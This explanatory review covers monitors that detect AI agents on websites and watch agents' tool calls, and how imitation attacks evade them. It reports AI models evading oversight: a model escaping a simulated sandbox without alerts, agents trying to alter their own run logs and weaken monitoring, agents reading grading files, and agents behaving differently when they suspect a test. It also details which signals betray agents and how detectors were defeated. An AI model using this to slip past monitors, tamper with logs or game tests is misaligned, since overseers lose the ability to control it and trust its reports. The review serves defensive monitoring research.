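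According to Akamai, the people its model wrongly labels as agents tend to open a page, click one link and leave. Like agents, they move directly and produce few events. Akamai expects that more information about timing would correct many of these errors, but some visits may be too short to classify.

In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, published a few weeks after the launch, Lee and Elmore say that control often passes from a person to an agent and back within one visit, as when a shopper browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an assistant. FP-Agent and the other experiments gave each visit a single label, which would be wrong for part of a visit like that. Lee and Elmore also report 206 million Precursor evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones, Cloudflare's term for the domains it manages, but these figures show how widely customers use the monitor,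 not how accurate it is.

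## Does recognition survive when agents are made to act more like people?

Recognition survived in one large experiment, where detectors caught all 1,274 sessions in which an AI agent imitated people. But the agent used the same automation software throughout, and the detectors seem to have recognized that software. A few months later, other researchers built an agent that wasn't limited to the same software, and it evaded existing detectors.

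### 1,274 imitations and no misses

For the large experiment, published in July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 ordinary sessions of Claude operating a Chrome browser. The agent did ten web tasks, such as filling in a form, logging in and dragging an item across the page. The human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. The researchers generated artificial records to represent scripted bots.

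They trained detectors to classify sessions as human, bot or agent, using equal numbers of each. They used three kinds of model: a transformer, a random forest, and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained each kind ten times on different random selections of the data and tested it on unseen sessions, including about 154 agent sessions each time. In all 30 runs, the detector identified every agent session and never misclassified a human or bot session as an agent's.

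The 1,274 imitation sessions came in four groups, each meant to be more human-like than the last. The imitator had recordings of real people's mouse movements and knew what the detectors measured, but could not see inside the trained models. The detectors' training data included the agent's ordinary sessions but none of the imitations. The detectors still labeled every imitation as an agent, including all 524 sessions in the group meant to be most human-like.

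This evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper suggests. The abstract reports 22,990 correct predictions for all three kinds of model, but the detailed results for the ten repeated imitation tests cover only gradient boosting. The transformer also detected every imitation, apparently in a single run. The 22,990 predictions count the same 2,299 sessions ten times, and the ordinary sessions among them seem to include some used to train the detector. The paper's pooled confidence interval, which puts the detection rate above 99.98%, is therefore too narrow.

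The 1,274 imitations are a better basis for an estimate. If they were independent, a miss rate above about 0.3% would probably have produced at least one miss, and there were none. That is still an excellent result, but it applies to one language model and one automation framework.

### Does a detector need a separate category for agents?

The same researchers also trained four detectors only on people and scripted bots, then tested them on the 1,025 ordinary agent sessions. The detectors could classify each agent only as a person or a bot.

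| Detector trained without agents | Agents classified as human |
|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% |
| Transformer | 34.5% |
| Random forest | 30.0% |
| XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting | 0% |

The errors disappeared when Choudhary and colleagues added agents to the training data as a third category. They call the gap architectural because a detector with two labels has no label for a third kind of visitor. But their results suggest that the training data mattered more than the number of labels, because XGBoost had the same two labels and caught every agent. They also acknowledge that a two-class detector would classify agents as bots if its training data labeled them that way.

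So a site that only wants to keep agents out may need examples of agents more than it needs a third category. The category is useful to a site that wants to treat a customer's shopping assistant differently from a scraper.

Choudhary and colleagues discount XGBoost's success as coincidental and brittle because it relied on the absence of certain browser events from the agent sessions. But by their own account, their three-class detectors relied on much the same absences, so if XGBoost is brittle for that reason, those detectors are too.

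### What the detectors recognized

Automation software sends the browser far fewer mouse events than a person does, even when the pointer follows a human-looking path. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their detectors recognized agents by how the software delivers input, not by how the agents reason.

The researchers had expected agents to stand out by their rhythm, a pause while the model chooses followed by a burst of actions, and had designed some measurements to capture it. They then removed measurements one at a time to see which ones the detector needed. By the tenth removal, they had taken out all four that captured the rhythm most directly, and the detector still caught every agent. It continued to do so with only two of its 17 measurements left, although it became less accurate at separating people from bots.

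In the same search, a detector using a single measurement caught every agent because it labeled every visitor an agent. Agents made up a third of the test data, so only a third of its alarms were correct. A high detection rate is therefore little evidence that a detector works unless its false alarm rate is also known.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of online surveys, offers some independent support for the idea that the way agents deliver their input gives them away. Three browsing agents filled in surveys, and Claude's typing triggered no keyboard events, although the page still registered its mouse movements. People who had disabled the page's scripts produced neither, so mouse movements without keyboard events could be a warning sign. Typing without keyboard events also let Claude get around the survey's restrictions on pasting.

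However, the removal test shows only that the detector worked without the pauses while it had an easier signal, not that the model's decisions leave no trace. Pauses helped Lugoloobi and colleagues tell models apart, so they might still be useful to a detector that could no longer rely on how input arrives, though it would probably make more errors.

A detector could also have learned to recognize the task rather than the agent, because people solving CAPTCHAs used only a mouse, while the agents typed and scrolled too. Choudhary and colleagues checked this by removing the measurements tied to typing, scrolling and pauses. The detectors still caught every agent, including the imitations, which largely rules out that explanation.

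The detectors could have learned differences between two recording systems as well as between people and agents, because all the human sessions came from another group's system and the agent sessions came from the researchers' own. Recording people and agents on the same tasks with the same system would separate these explanations. Choudhary and colleagues recommend matching the tasks in future work.

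If their interpretation is right, the result holds only while agents use this kind of automation software. They expect it to extend to other software that controls the browser through the same underlying protocol, but they say this is untested. They also expect their detector to miss agents that deliver input in a different way.

### Results without that restriction

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that released detectors accepted a purpose-built agent as human, but that classifiers trained on the agent's output could partly distinguish it from humans.

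The frozen detectors failed here, as they had against unfamiliar kinds of forged typing. Training on the forgeries helped less than it usually had with typing, which may mean the agent did behave more like a person. But the tests had little human data for comparison. The form-filling tests used 11 human sessions from six people, all researchers who had worked on one of the detectors, and the mouse tests held back data from only three users.

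Such a small sample could bias the result in either direction. A classifier can learn little about how people vary from 11 human sessions, so it may miss differences that a company with millions of visits could find. But some people outside the sample may behave more like the agent than the six people in it did. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a detector that wrongly flags one human session in five would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none in 11 independent sessions.

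Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Turing Test on Screen* that, on phones, simple rules weakened far more than trained classifiers. In one test on social media apps, a rule's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.4%, while two trained classifiers were still 87.5% and 97.7% accurate.

Fayolle and colleagues found that features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to recognize. The agent was recognizable by its browser and network connection rather than its behavior, so a site that checks all three may catch an agent that would pass a check of its behavior alone.

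An imitator may also want to pass as an AI agent instead of a person, especially on a site that welcomes agents and blocks ordinary bots. Xu and Li included scripts that posed as people and scripts that posed as agents. None of their four classifiers labeled a program as a person, but one labeled 47 script visits as agents and another labeled 46. It is unclear how many of those visits came from the scripts posing as agents.

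Bots and agents already disguise themselves outside the laboratory. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that bots posing as AI agents made 414,210 visits to one marketplace to test stolen passwords. It also describes a real agent that passed itself off as an ordinary desktop browser. These cases show that false identities work on some sites, but they are weak evidence about behavioral monitors, because software can claim to be an agent or a desktop browser without imitating how one behaves.

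Vendors' own tests are not much more help. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a comparison by Resemble AI, which has its own detector. Resemble AI's detector caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents, while six other tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8%. Rijo points out that neither figure comes with a sample size or the rate at which humans were wrongly flagged. Without that rate, a high score is hard to interpret, because a tool that flagged every visitor would also catch every agent.

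### The precedent of forged typing

Some early keystroke monitors looked secure because the imitators were weak. Stefan and colleagues tested a monitor against forgers that had no data on the target, and the monitor had been trained on the same kind of forgery. Imitators that had a short recording of the target's typing did far better against other monitors.

The July experiment with AI agents was in some ways a harder test for the detectors, because they had not trained on the imitations and the imitator could draw on real human movements. However, the imitator could not change how its actions reached the browser. Ranking imitators only by what they know about normal behavior would miss this weakness.

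Both experiments excluded stronger imitators by assumption. Stefan and colleagues assumed that nobody had recorded the target's keystrokes, and Choudhary and colleagues assumed that the agent would keep using its automation software. Many real imitators fit each assumption, and a monitor that stops them is useful. But neither result is much evidence about imitators who don't fit the assumption.

Motion sensors on phones are perhaps a closer precedent. They protected some monitors well against a forger who had no data on how the target moved the phone, but people who had watched video of the target easily deceived a touch monitor that relied on motion sensors. An extra signal protects a monitor as long as imitators can't reproduce it. The way an agent's input reaches the browser may be another such signal.

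As long as automation software leaves a trace that people never produce, a monitor can detect an agent from a short observation. Without that trace, the monitor has to rely on smaller differences in behavior, which may take much longer to detect. The November experiment suggests that such differences remained in one agent, but the human sample was too small to estimate their size.

Existing monitors will probably keep recognizing most agents that make no special effort to seem human, and many that make only a superficial one. The keystroke evidence gives little reason to expect them to recognize an imitator who can change everything the monitor sees. This judgment rests on a few experiments on different systems, and better tests could change it.

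### Tests that are still missing

Choudhary and colleagues and the November study recorded individual tasks. None of these imitation experiments followed an agent through an hour or more of varied browsing. A long session could make agents easier to recognize, since small differences from human behavior add up if they persist. Lee and Elmore say that suspicious behavior on Cloudflare's network often begins partway through a visit, so a single check at the start would miss it. They do not report how often their monitor catches this behavior or how often it wrongly flags people.

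The seven agents in the FP-Agent records also ran on only seven devices. When Nilforushan and colleagues reanalyzed the records, a model using browser features had an AUC of 0.980 on browser setups it had not seen, but only 0.618 on devices it had not seen. This supports the suspicion that some of the original study's success came from recognizing the researchers' computers.

That reanalysis covered browser features, and nobody has published an equivalent test of behavior under imitation. Behavioral signals could have the same problem, because event timings also depend on the computer and browser. Kang and colleagues note that the behavioral signals they measured depend on the page's content and the test conditions. The same imitation might therefore pass on one laptop and fail on another.

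The experiments also cover only one or two steps of adaptation. Researchers either test an imitator against a fixed detector or train a new detector on the imitation and measure it once. On a real site, the company may update its monitor after an attack, and the imitator may then respond. Cloudflare used to announce each new version of its machine-learning detector as a product launch, which Lee and Elmore consider too slow when bots adapt within hours or minutes. They have announced a replacement that learns continuously from traffic, but give no error rates for it.

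Updating a monitor frequently may not be enough. Training Lotto and colleagues' detector on more kinds of forged typing sometimes made it worse at catching kinds it had previously recognized. To find out whether the same happens with AI agents, researchers would have to let the agents and the monitor adapt to each other over several rounds, and keep testing the monitor on old imitations, new imitations, and people it has never seen.

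## Do the same results apply to monitors of an agent's commands and tool calls?

The results for typing apply only in part. An adversary can study an agent's normal commands much as it can study a person's typing, and intruders found ways to disguise their activity from similar monitors more than twenty years ago. But an agent that steals a file has to read the file and send it somewhere, however normal the rest of its work looks, and an operator with good logs can see both steps. Few researchers have tested action monitors for language-model agents against an informed imitator, so far fewer error rates are available for these monitors than for typing monitors.

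### From a log to a score

An action monitor works from a record of what the agent did. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, combines a record of the exchange between the user, the agent and its tools with a record from the computer the agent runs on. The computer's record covers the programs the agent starts, the files it changes and its network activity. It is needed because an agent's reply may leave out some of what it did.

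The monitor then scores each new run against a baseline of normal ones. Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices. In every past run, it read the invoice, looked up the supplier, checked the order, paid, and filed a record. A simple monitor lists every pair of consecutive calls in those runs, then counts the pairs in a new run that are not on the list. The runs below are invented.

| Run | Calls | New pairs |
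|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | read, look up, check, pay, file | 0 |
| Unfamiliar supplier | read, look up, search the web, look up, check, pay, file | 2 |
| Payment before any check | read, pay, look up, check, file | 3 |
| Payment to a thief's account | read, look up, check, pay, file | 0 |

With a threshold of 3, the monitor flags only the run that paid before checking. With a threshold of 2, it also flags the harmless run with the unfamiliar supplier. No threshold catches the theft without flagging every run, because the calls came in the usual order and only the account number was wrong. The account number is an argument, a value the agent passes to the tool. A monitor that reads arguments could detect that this supplier has never used that account, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a supplier changed banks.

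### How well published detectors work

*TraceAegis* checks the order and content of an agent's tool calls. It learns from normal runs which tools may follow which, and a language model then summarizes the conditions under which each step occurs. Its main test used two agents, one that directed patients to hospital departments and one that filed purchase requests. For each agent, the data contained 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had calls in an unfamiliar order. The other half had a familiar order but content that did not fit, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

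TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal runs of the hospital agent when it used the language model that gave the best overall result. The reported precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% of normal runs. It caught 148 of the 150 abnormal runs with a familiar order and 141 of the 150 with an unfamiliar one. The same language model working alone caught 233 of the 300. In a separate exercise at a technology company, staff playing the attackers disrupted the workflow of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 altered sequences.

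*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* shows more clearly how much content helps. Its main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered a tool's input, output, or both. A neural network given the tool names but not the text had an AUC of 0.64. The same type of network reached 0.917 when given the text, and a method based on decision trees reached 0.975.

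Those scores are for tasks missing from the training data. On a random split, where the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the AUC without text was much higher, at 0.90, apparently because the network had learned which tools went with which task. Even with the text, the network had trouble detecting attacks that changed only a tool's input, as the theft in the invoice example does. In one test, it caught 21 of 57 such attacks (37%), compared with 87% of attacks that changed both input and output.

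All the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize that model's writing as well as attacks.

Neither project tested an imitator who adapted to the detector. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations, including these two, and found that only one, of a monitor named Praetor, tested such an imitator. The usual adversary in this research plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. Usually neither the adversary nor the agent tries to make the resulting calls look routine. Most of these detection rates are therefore best compared with the rates for zero-effort impostors in typing studies.

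Abbasi and colleagues altered a single quantity that an attacker could control and left their own detectors unchanged. One detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, another's from 68% to zero, and a third's, which read the text of each step, from 80% to 53%. They measured only the detectors' scores, not whether the altered attacks would still have worked. On a second dataset, the same change made one detector slightly better at catching attacks. The large drops are still worrying because they occurred without close imitation of normal behavior.

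### The older evidence from intrusion detection

Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. A program makes a system call when it asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file or start another program. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behavior by the short patterns in its system calls. In their first experiments, these patterns stayed stable while standard Unix programs ran normally, and the researchers detected several common intrusions into mail and printing software by looking for departures from them.

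The attackers in that work were not trying to imitate normal patterns. Six years later, Wagner and Soto's *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* introduced the idea of a mimicry attack, in which an intruder disguises an intrusion so that the monitor does not detect it. Wagner and Soto broke the security of one published detector and confirmed the result by attacking a working version of a monitor. They demonstrated this on particular systems and did not measure how often such attacks succeed, so the paper has no direct counterpart to a false acceptance rate. It does show that, as with typing, success at detecting ordinary intrusions was poor evidence of success at detecting disguised ones.

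Later monitors used provenance graphs, which map how programs, files and network connections affected one another. This lets a monitor look at an action's origins and consequences as well as its place in a sequence. Goyal, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, found that mimicry attacks still worked against these monitors, and they attribute this to choices the monitors' designers had made repeatedly. *MirGuard* (2025) also describes learned provenance monitors as vulnerable to manipulation and proposes a more robust design.

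TraceAegis may have the same weakness to imitation, because it borrows the idea of provenance analysis from software security, though nobody seems to have tested this. Agents may also be harder to protect than the older programs. A mail server does much the same thing every day, while an agent may fix a bug in the morning and research a supplier in the afternoon. That variety would give an attacker more ways to pass as normal.

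However, an intruder cannot always disguise the steps that gain entry to a computer. The intruder does not fully control these steps, so they may raise an alarm even when the later ones look normal. Goyal and colleagues credit Wagner and Soto with the question of whether malicious acts differ innately from ordinary ones. For AI agents, the answer probably depends on the kind of harm.

### Who can copy an agent's habits?

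An attacker and an operator can both learn what an agent's normal activity looks like, as they can with typing. Anyone with access to the same model and tools can run them on similar tasks and record what the agent does, which is easier than recording a stranger at a keyboard. The operator keeps some advantage because its assignments, files and customers may be private.

*AgentProv* (2026) provides some direct evidence on informed imitation of tool use, although the imitator's aim was different. It checks whether a company that sells access to a language model has secretly substituted another one, by comparing how the models choose tools. AgentProv rejected both substitute models that were instructed to imitate the original, at every level of knowledge tested, including when they had examples of the original's choices. A substitute trained to copy the original passed on the test tasks it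 had practiced but failed on new ones.

In that last result, the substitute could imitate the original only on tasks it had prepared for, which resembles the difference between a fixed password and free text. The trained substitute was a small model that had learned from only 48 kinds of task. A larger model trained on more examples might imitate the original better.

An agent can issue any sequence of commands that its permissions allow, as fast as its equipment allows, without having to retrain physical habits as a person copying someone's typing does. The biometric results for programs are therefore a better guide here than those for people.

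In many cases, a misbehaving agent does not need to imitate anyone. Keystroke monitors are designed to detect a stranger using someone else's account, but an agent that follows planted instructions is the same agent the operator installed, with the same model, tools and habits. The same is true if the model does something forbidden without outside influence. Even perfect identification of the agent would not show whether its work was legitimate. The closest human equivalent is an employee who steals from the company under their own login, and monitoring typing rhythm offers little protection against that.

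### A baseline that keeps changing

People's typing drifts over weeks, but an agent can change in a day, when its operator installs a new model or gives it a new tool. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) also points to smaller changes. Many agents follow text files that describe their skills or store their memories, and these files change as the agent works. An agent that was trustworthy last month therefore needs another check. The paper also cites a demonstration by Cisco researchers in which malicious instructions in a coding agent's memory file altered its behavior in later sessions. A monitor that relearned its baseline after every change could come to accept such behavior as normal.

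Abbasi and colleagues tested how well detectors work when an agent uses unfamiliar tools. They trained the detectors on all the tools, then hid the names of some or all of them. With every name visible, a neural network that read the sequence of calls had an AUC of 0.936 and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless runs. With every name hidden, its AUC fell to 0.674 and it flagged 73.7% of harmless runs. A much simpler detector that never used tool names had an AUC of 0.830 throughout.

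Hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training solves part of this problem. When the researchers did this, the network's false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Its AUC still dropped to 0.794 when all the names were hidden. An operator can also rerun old tasks after each update.

Changing the setting hurt the detectors' performance more than changing the tools did. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial records of agents at work, and tested them on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by five language models. They also trained and tested detectors within each collection. The table gives the AUCs.

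| What the detector used | Within AgentDrift | Within AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics about the calls | 0.830 | 0.741 | 0.482 |
| The same statistics and the order of calls | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Full text of calls and results | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.520 |

The detector that read the full text was almost perfect within each collection but close to guessing across collections. It had mostly learned how each collection was made. For example, one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the normal ones. Similarly, the mouse monitors may have recognized a user's computer. Operators therefore can't assume that a detector with excellent published scores will work on their own agents.

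AlignmentCheck, an action monitor released by Meta, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.930. It uses a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. Judging actions against the request instead of a learned baseline may avoid some of the trouble with shifting baselines, since the request changes along with the work. But Abbasi and colleagues note that Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo, so the score may be too high. The monitor's own decision rule also flagged 17% of the normal runs on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues did not test the monitor against an agent that tried to make a forbidden action look useful for the request.

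### Actions that normal work never needs

Someone who perfectly imitates a customer's typing can log in, and the typing monitor then has nothing to detect. In many cases, though, an agent can't do harm while perfectly imitating normal work. To leak customer records, for example, it has to send them somewhere they should not go. If no legitimate task involves sending them there, that one action may be enough to expose the agent, however much ordinary activity surrounds it.

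*AgentShield* (2026) tests an artificial version of this idea by giving agents decoy tools to catch hijacked agents. The test covered 48 attacks on four models in three languages, each run three times, for a total of 1,728 runs. Some of the attackers knew the names of the decoys, and some knew every layer of the defense. No attack on the commercial models evaded detection.

The result is encouraging, but 1,728 greatly overstates how much evidence there is. One commercial model refused every attack, so the monitor had nothing to catch. The paper gives a count of successful attacks for only one other commercial model, and the monitor caught all 43. Even if those attacks were independent, a monitor that missed 5% of successful attacks would have about a one-in-nine chance of catching all 43.

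Other harmful actions are less distinctive. A coding agent may need to read passwords, delete files and contact outside servers as part of its normal work, and a payment to the wrong account uses the same tool as a correct payment. The monitor therefore has to judge the details and purpose of such actions, and an imitator can try to make both look ordinary.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, suggest that how often a monitor catches an agent depends on the difficulty of the harmful task. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, describes an experiment in which models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alert, compared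 with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all attempts when escape required the most complex actions.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The figure is also not a miss rate, because an attempt counted only if the model both escaped and avoided an alert, so the increase may partly reflect greater skill at escaping. Still, an adversary that can reach its goal in a few ordinary-looking steps gives an action monitor little evidence to detect it by. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's work, concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

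### Who writes the log?

An operator's greatest advantage over a website is probably that it can record its agents' activity on machines it controls, where every network connection an agent opens leaves a trace that can be recorded. A website has to rely on the typing and pointer data that a visitor's computer sends, which a forger can falsify.

The advantage depends on where the record comes from. Because an agent's own account of a run contains only what the agent reports, *AgentSpy* (2026) runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every program it starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, this record showed unrelated activity in 18% and showed the agent reading the grading files in 7%. A monitor that checked only the final result would have approved those runs. AgentSpy's security check also flagged four of five categories of attack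 with no false alarms.

Many learned monitors use a narrower record. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) surveys several that take tool names, arguments and results as input. If a tool starts another program that does something else, the record may show only an ordinary call.

Operators also have to keep agents from changing their logs, because an agent that could rewrite them would not need to imitate normal activity. OpenAI said that some of its agents tried to alter their own run logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, 凤凰网 reports. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully altered their recorded reasoning.

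### Baselines measured in tests

Before releasing an agent, an operator may have little besides test runs to learn normal behavior from. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. A baseline measured in tests may therefore describe how a model acts when it suspects a test rather than how it acts at work.

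A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic's audits looked for a connection between the two, using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the audits linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but notes that Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size or direction. A model might be more cautious in tests, in which case the baseline would reflect unusually cautious behavior and the monitor would raise false alarms once the agent started real work. It might also behave badly in a test because it assumes that nothing is at stake.

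A person enrolling in a keystroke monitor wants it to recognize them later, so they have good reason to type as they usually do. A model that acts differently under observation could give the operator a misleading baseline before any imitation begins. Learning the baseline from real work avoids this problem, but real logs may contain harmful runs that nobody noticed, and the monitor would learn those as normal too. An operator could compare the same kinds of task under observation and in real work to see how far the baselines differ.

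## What do false alarms cost, and how do they limit a stricter monitor?

A company whose monitor misses imitators can lower its alarm threshold, but the monitor then stops more legitimate visitors too. Because legitimate visitors usually far outnumber unwanted ones, even a small rise in the false-alarm rate can add more false alarms than correct ones. The monitor can also wrongly stop the same people every time.

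### A million sessions

Suppose a website gets one million sessions, and 1% of them (10,000) come from unwanted AI agents. Its monitor detects 95% of those agents and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. That makes 9,500 correct alarms and 19,800 false ones, so about 32% of the alarms are correct. If the agents imitate people well enough to cut the detection rate to 40%, correct alarms fall to 4,000, false ones stay at 19,800, and about 17% of the alarms are correct.

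How much the company can recover by moving the threshold depends on how far the two groups' scores overlap. The next table assumes that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the monitor still detects 40% of imitators at a 2% false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Imitators caught | Legitimate sessions flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 990 | 50% |
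| 2% | 40% | 19,800 | 17% |
| 10% | 70% | 99,000 | 7% |
| 44% | 95% | 434,000 | 2% |

The company would have to flag 44% of its legitimate visitors to catch 95% of the agents again. If it wanted half its alarms to be correct, it would catch only a tenth of the imitators. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly.

How often an alarm is right depends on the share of unwanted agents as well as on the monitor. If these agents made up 10% of sessions instead of 1%, 84% of alarms from the monitor with a 2% false alarm rate would be right before the agents imitated normal activity, and 69% afterward. A site under heavy attack can therefore justify a stricter setting than one with few attacks.

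In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. *Intrusion Detection*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, adds that people may ignore or disable a system that raises false alarms too often.

Harmful runs are probably much rarer when an operator monitors its own agents. If one run in a million is harmful, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of runs raises about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful run. But the operator can send those alarms to a slower, more careful check without turning away a customer.

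A website's false alarms take up its visitors' time. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, cites an estimate by Cloudflare's developers that a CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds on average. If the site in the example gave a CAPTCHA to everyone it flagged, legitimate visitors would spend about 176 hours on the 19,800 false alarms. At the strictest setting in the table, they would spend about 3,900 hours.

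### When the same impostor always gets through

A company could also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because responding to every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Suppose the company acts only after two alarms in a row, and the monitor's errors are independent. The false-alarm rate then falls from 2% to 0.04%. The monitor still catches about 90% of agents that don't imitate anyone, and about 96% of these double alarms are correct. If a single check detects imitators 40% of the time, the monitor catches only 16% of them after two checks, though 80% of the double alarms are correct. If the monitor makes the same mistakes about the same visitors every time, the second check doesn't help.

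*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (Eberz and colleagues, 2017) reports that such repeated mistakes are common. The study used 16 datasets on eye movements, walking, touchscreen gestures and mouse movements, but none on typing. The impostors were other participants, so nobody was trying to imitate the user.

Researchers usually report average error rates, which don't show how the errors are spread across impostors. A false acceptance rate of 10% could mean that every impostor passes one check in ten, or that one impostor in ten passes every check and the others never pass.

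If a tenth of impostors' attempts pass a check, either every impostor has a 10% chance of passing or a tenth of impostors always pass. The two cases are about equally bad for a single login, but they differ under continuous monitoring. An impostor with a 10% chance of passing each check has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five independent checks, while one who always passes can stay for as long as they like. Collecting more evidence over the session doesn't help catch the second kind, because the monitor keeps measuring features on which the impostor and the user look alike.

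False rejections accumulate too. A monitor that checks a user every minute of an eight-hour day and wrongly rejects them 1% of the time will interrupt them about five times.

Eberz's doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (2018), reports that in nine of the 16 datasets, at least one impostor passed as some user every time. This happened for about 2% of impostor-user pairs in both mouse datasets, even though their equal error rates were below 10%. In the touchscreen data, no impostor passed as any user more than 40% of the time. Eleven of the 16 datasets contain eye movements from just two experiments, with 30 and 10 people, so the evidence is less varied than the number of datasets might suggest.

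Eberz and colleagues recommend reporting the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if all impostors succeed equally often and close to 1 if a few of them account for nearly all the successes. They warn that a feature can lower a monitor's average error and still make it less secure. Their main example is pupil size, which in one dataset cut the equal error rate from 19.8% to 6.9% when added but raised the Gini coefficient for false acceptances from 0.77 to 0.92.

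That example doesn't support the warning very well. Adding pupil size made the remaining successes more concentrated, but it also cut the share of impostor-user pairs in which the impostor always passed from 9% to 2%. The number of impostors who always pass seems more useful to a company than the Gini coefficient alone.

The 2017 paper also gives a reason to expect more errors in practice than in published results. Of the 25 papers it reviewed, 13 either trained the monitor on data from the impostors it would later face or drew the training data at random from the whole recording, which lets a monitor learn from behavior that came after the test. Another six didn't explain how they chose their training data. On the researchers' own datasets, these two flaws made error rates look up to 63% and 81% lower, respectively. A company that relied on such a paper could badly underestimate how many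 false alarms it would get.

### Who gets flagged?

Eberz argues that concentrating false rejections on a few people can be convenient, because the company can check those people another way. In one of the eye-movement datasets, 28 of the 30 users were never wrongly rejected. The average error rate implies that the monitor rejected the other two nearly every time, which may be because the eye tracker was badly calibrated. On a website, the users wrongly rejected might be people with disabilities, and the alternative check might be a puzzle they can't solve.

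Several ordinary ways of using a computer leave traces similar to those that reveal agents. Someone who presses a button from the keyboard produces a click with no pointer movement before it, and dictation software can fill in a field without any key presses. A remote desktop sends input over a network, which can delay events or bunch them together. Unfamiliar equipment can also raise error rates, as it did for the mouse monitors. One person's typing can change even within a session on the same keyboard. *Assentication* (2017), a paper on recognizing people by how they sit, notes that typing rhythm shifts when someone gets tired or types with one hand.

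Treating pasting as a sign of an agent, as FP-Agent did, conflicts with security advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires services that follow its guidelines to allow password managers and autofill, and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* also recommends letting people paste passwords. According to the vendor TypingDNA, in *NIST SP 800-63B-4 Introduces “Session Monitoring”*, the same guidelines list typing cadence among the signals a service can watch after login. A service that follows both parts has to accept customers who don't type their passwords.

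Nobody seems to have published the rate at which behavioral monitors wrongly flag people who use assistive technology. The closest evidence concerns version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA, the "I'm not a robot" checkbox, which used mouse movement and keyboard navigation among many other signals. W3C says users had widely observed that keyboard navigation, which many people with assistive technology rely on, led to a traditional CAPTCHA that they might not be able to solve. The problem was not universal, since W3C's own tests on Google's demonstration page mostly succeeded. Blocking cookies or browsing in a private window could apparently lead to a traditional CAPTCHA too.

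Such a fallback can exclude some people entirely. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports that screen reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web in a 2023–2024 survey by the accessibility organization WebAIM. New Zealand Government guidance advises avoiding CAPTCHAs where possible. W3C welcomes checks that run in the background, because visitors don't have to do anything, but notes that a site still has to decide what to do when a check returns an ambiguous score.

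A low average false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 1% of the legitimate sessions in the earlier example come from people with unusual input, and the monitor flags half of them. If it flags about 1.5% of the other legitimate sessions, the overall false-alarm rate is still about 2%. A test on a few dozen students, like those in the agent studies, could easily include nobody from that group.

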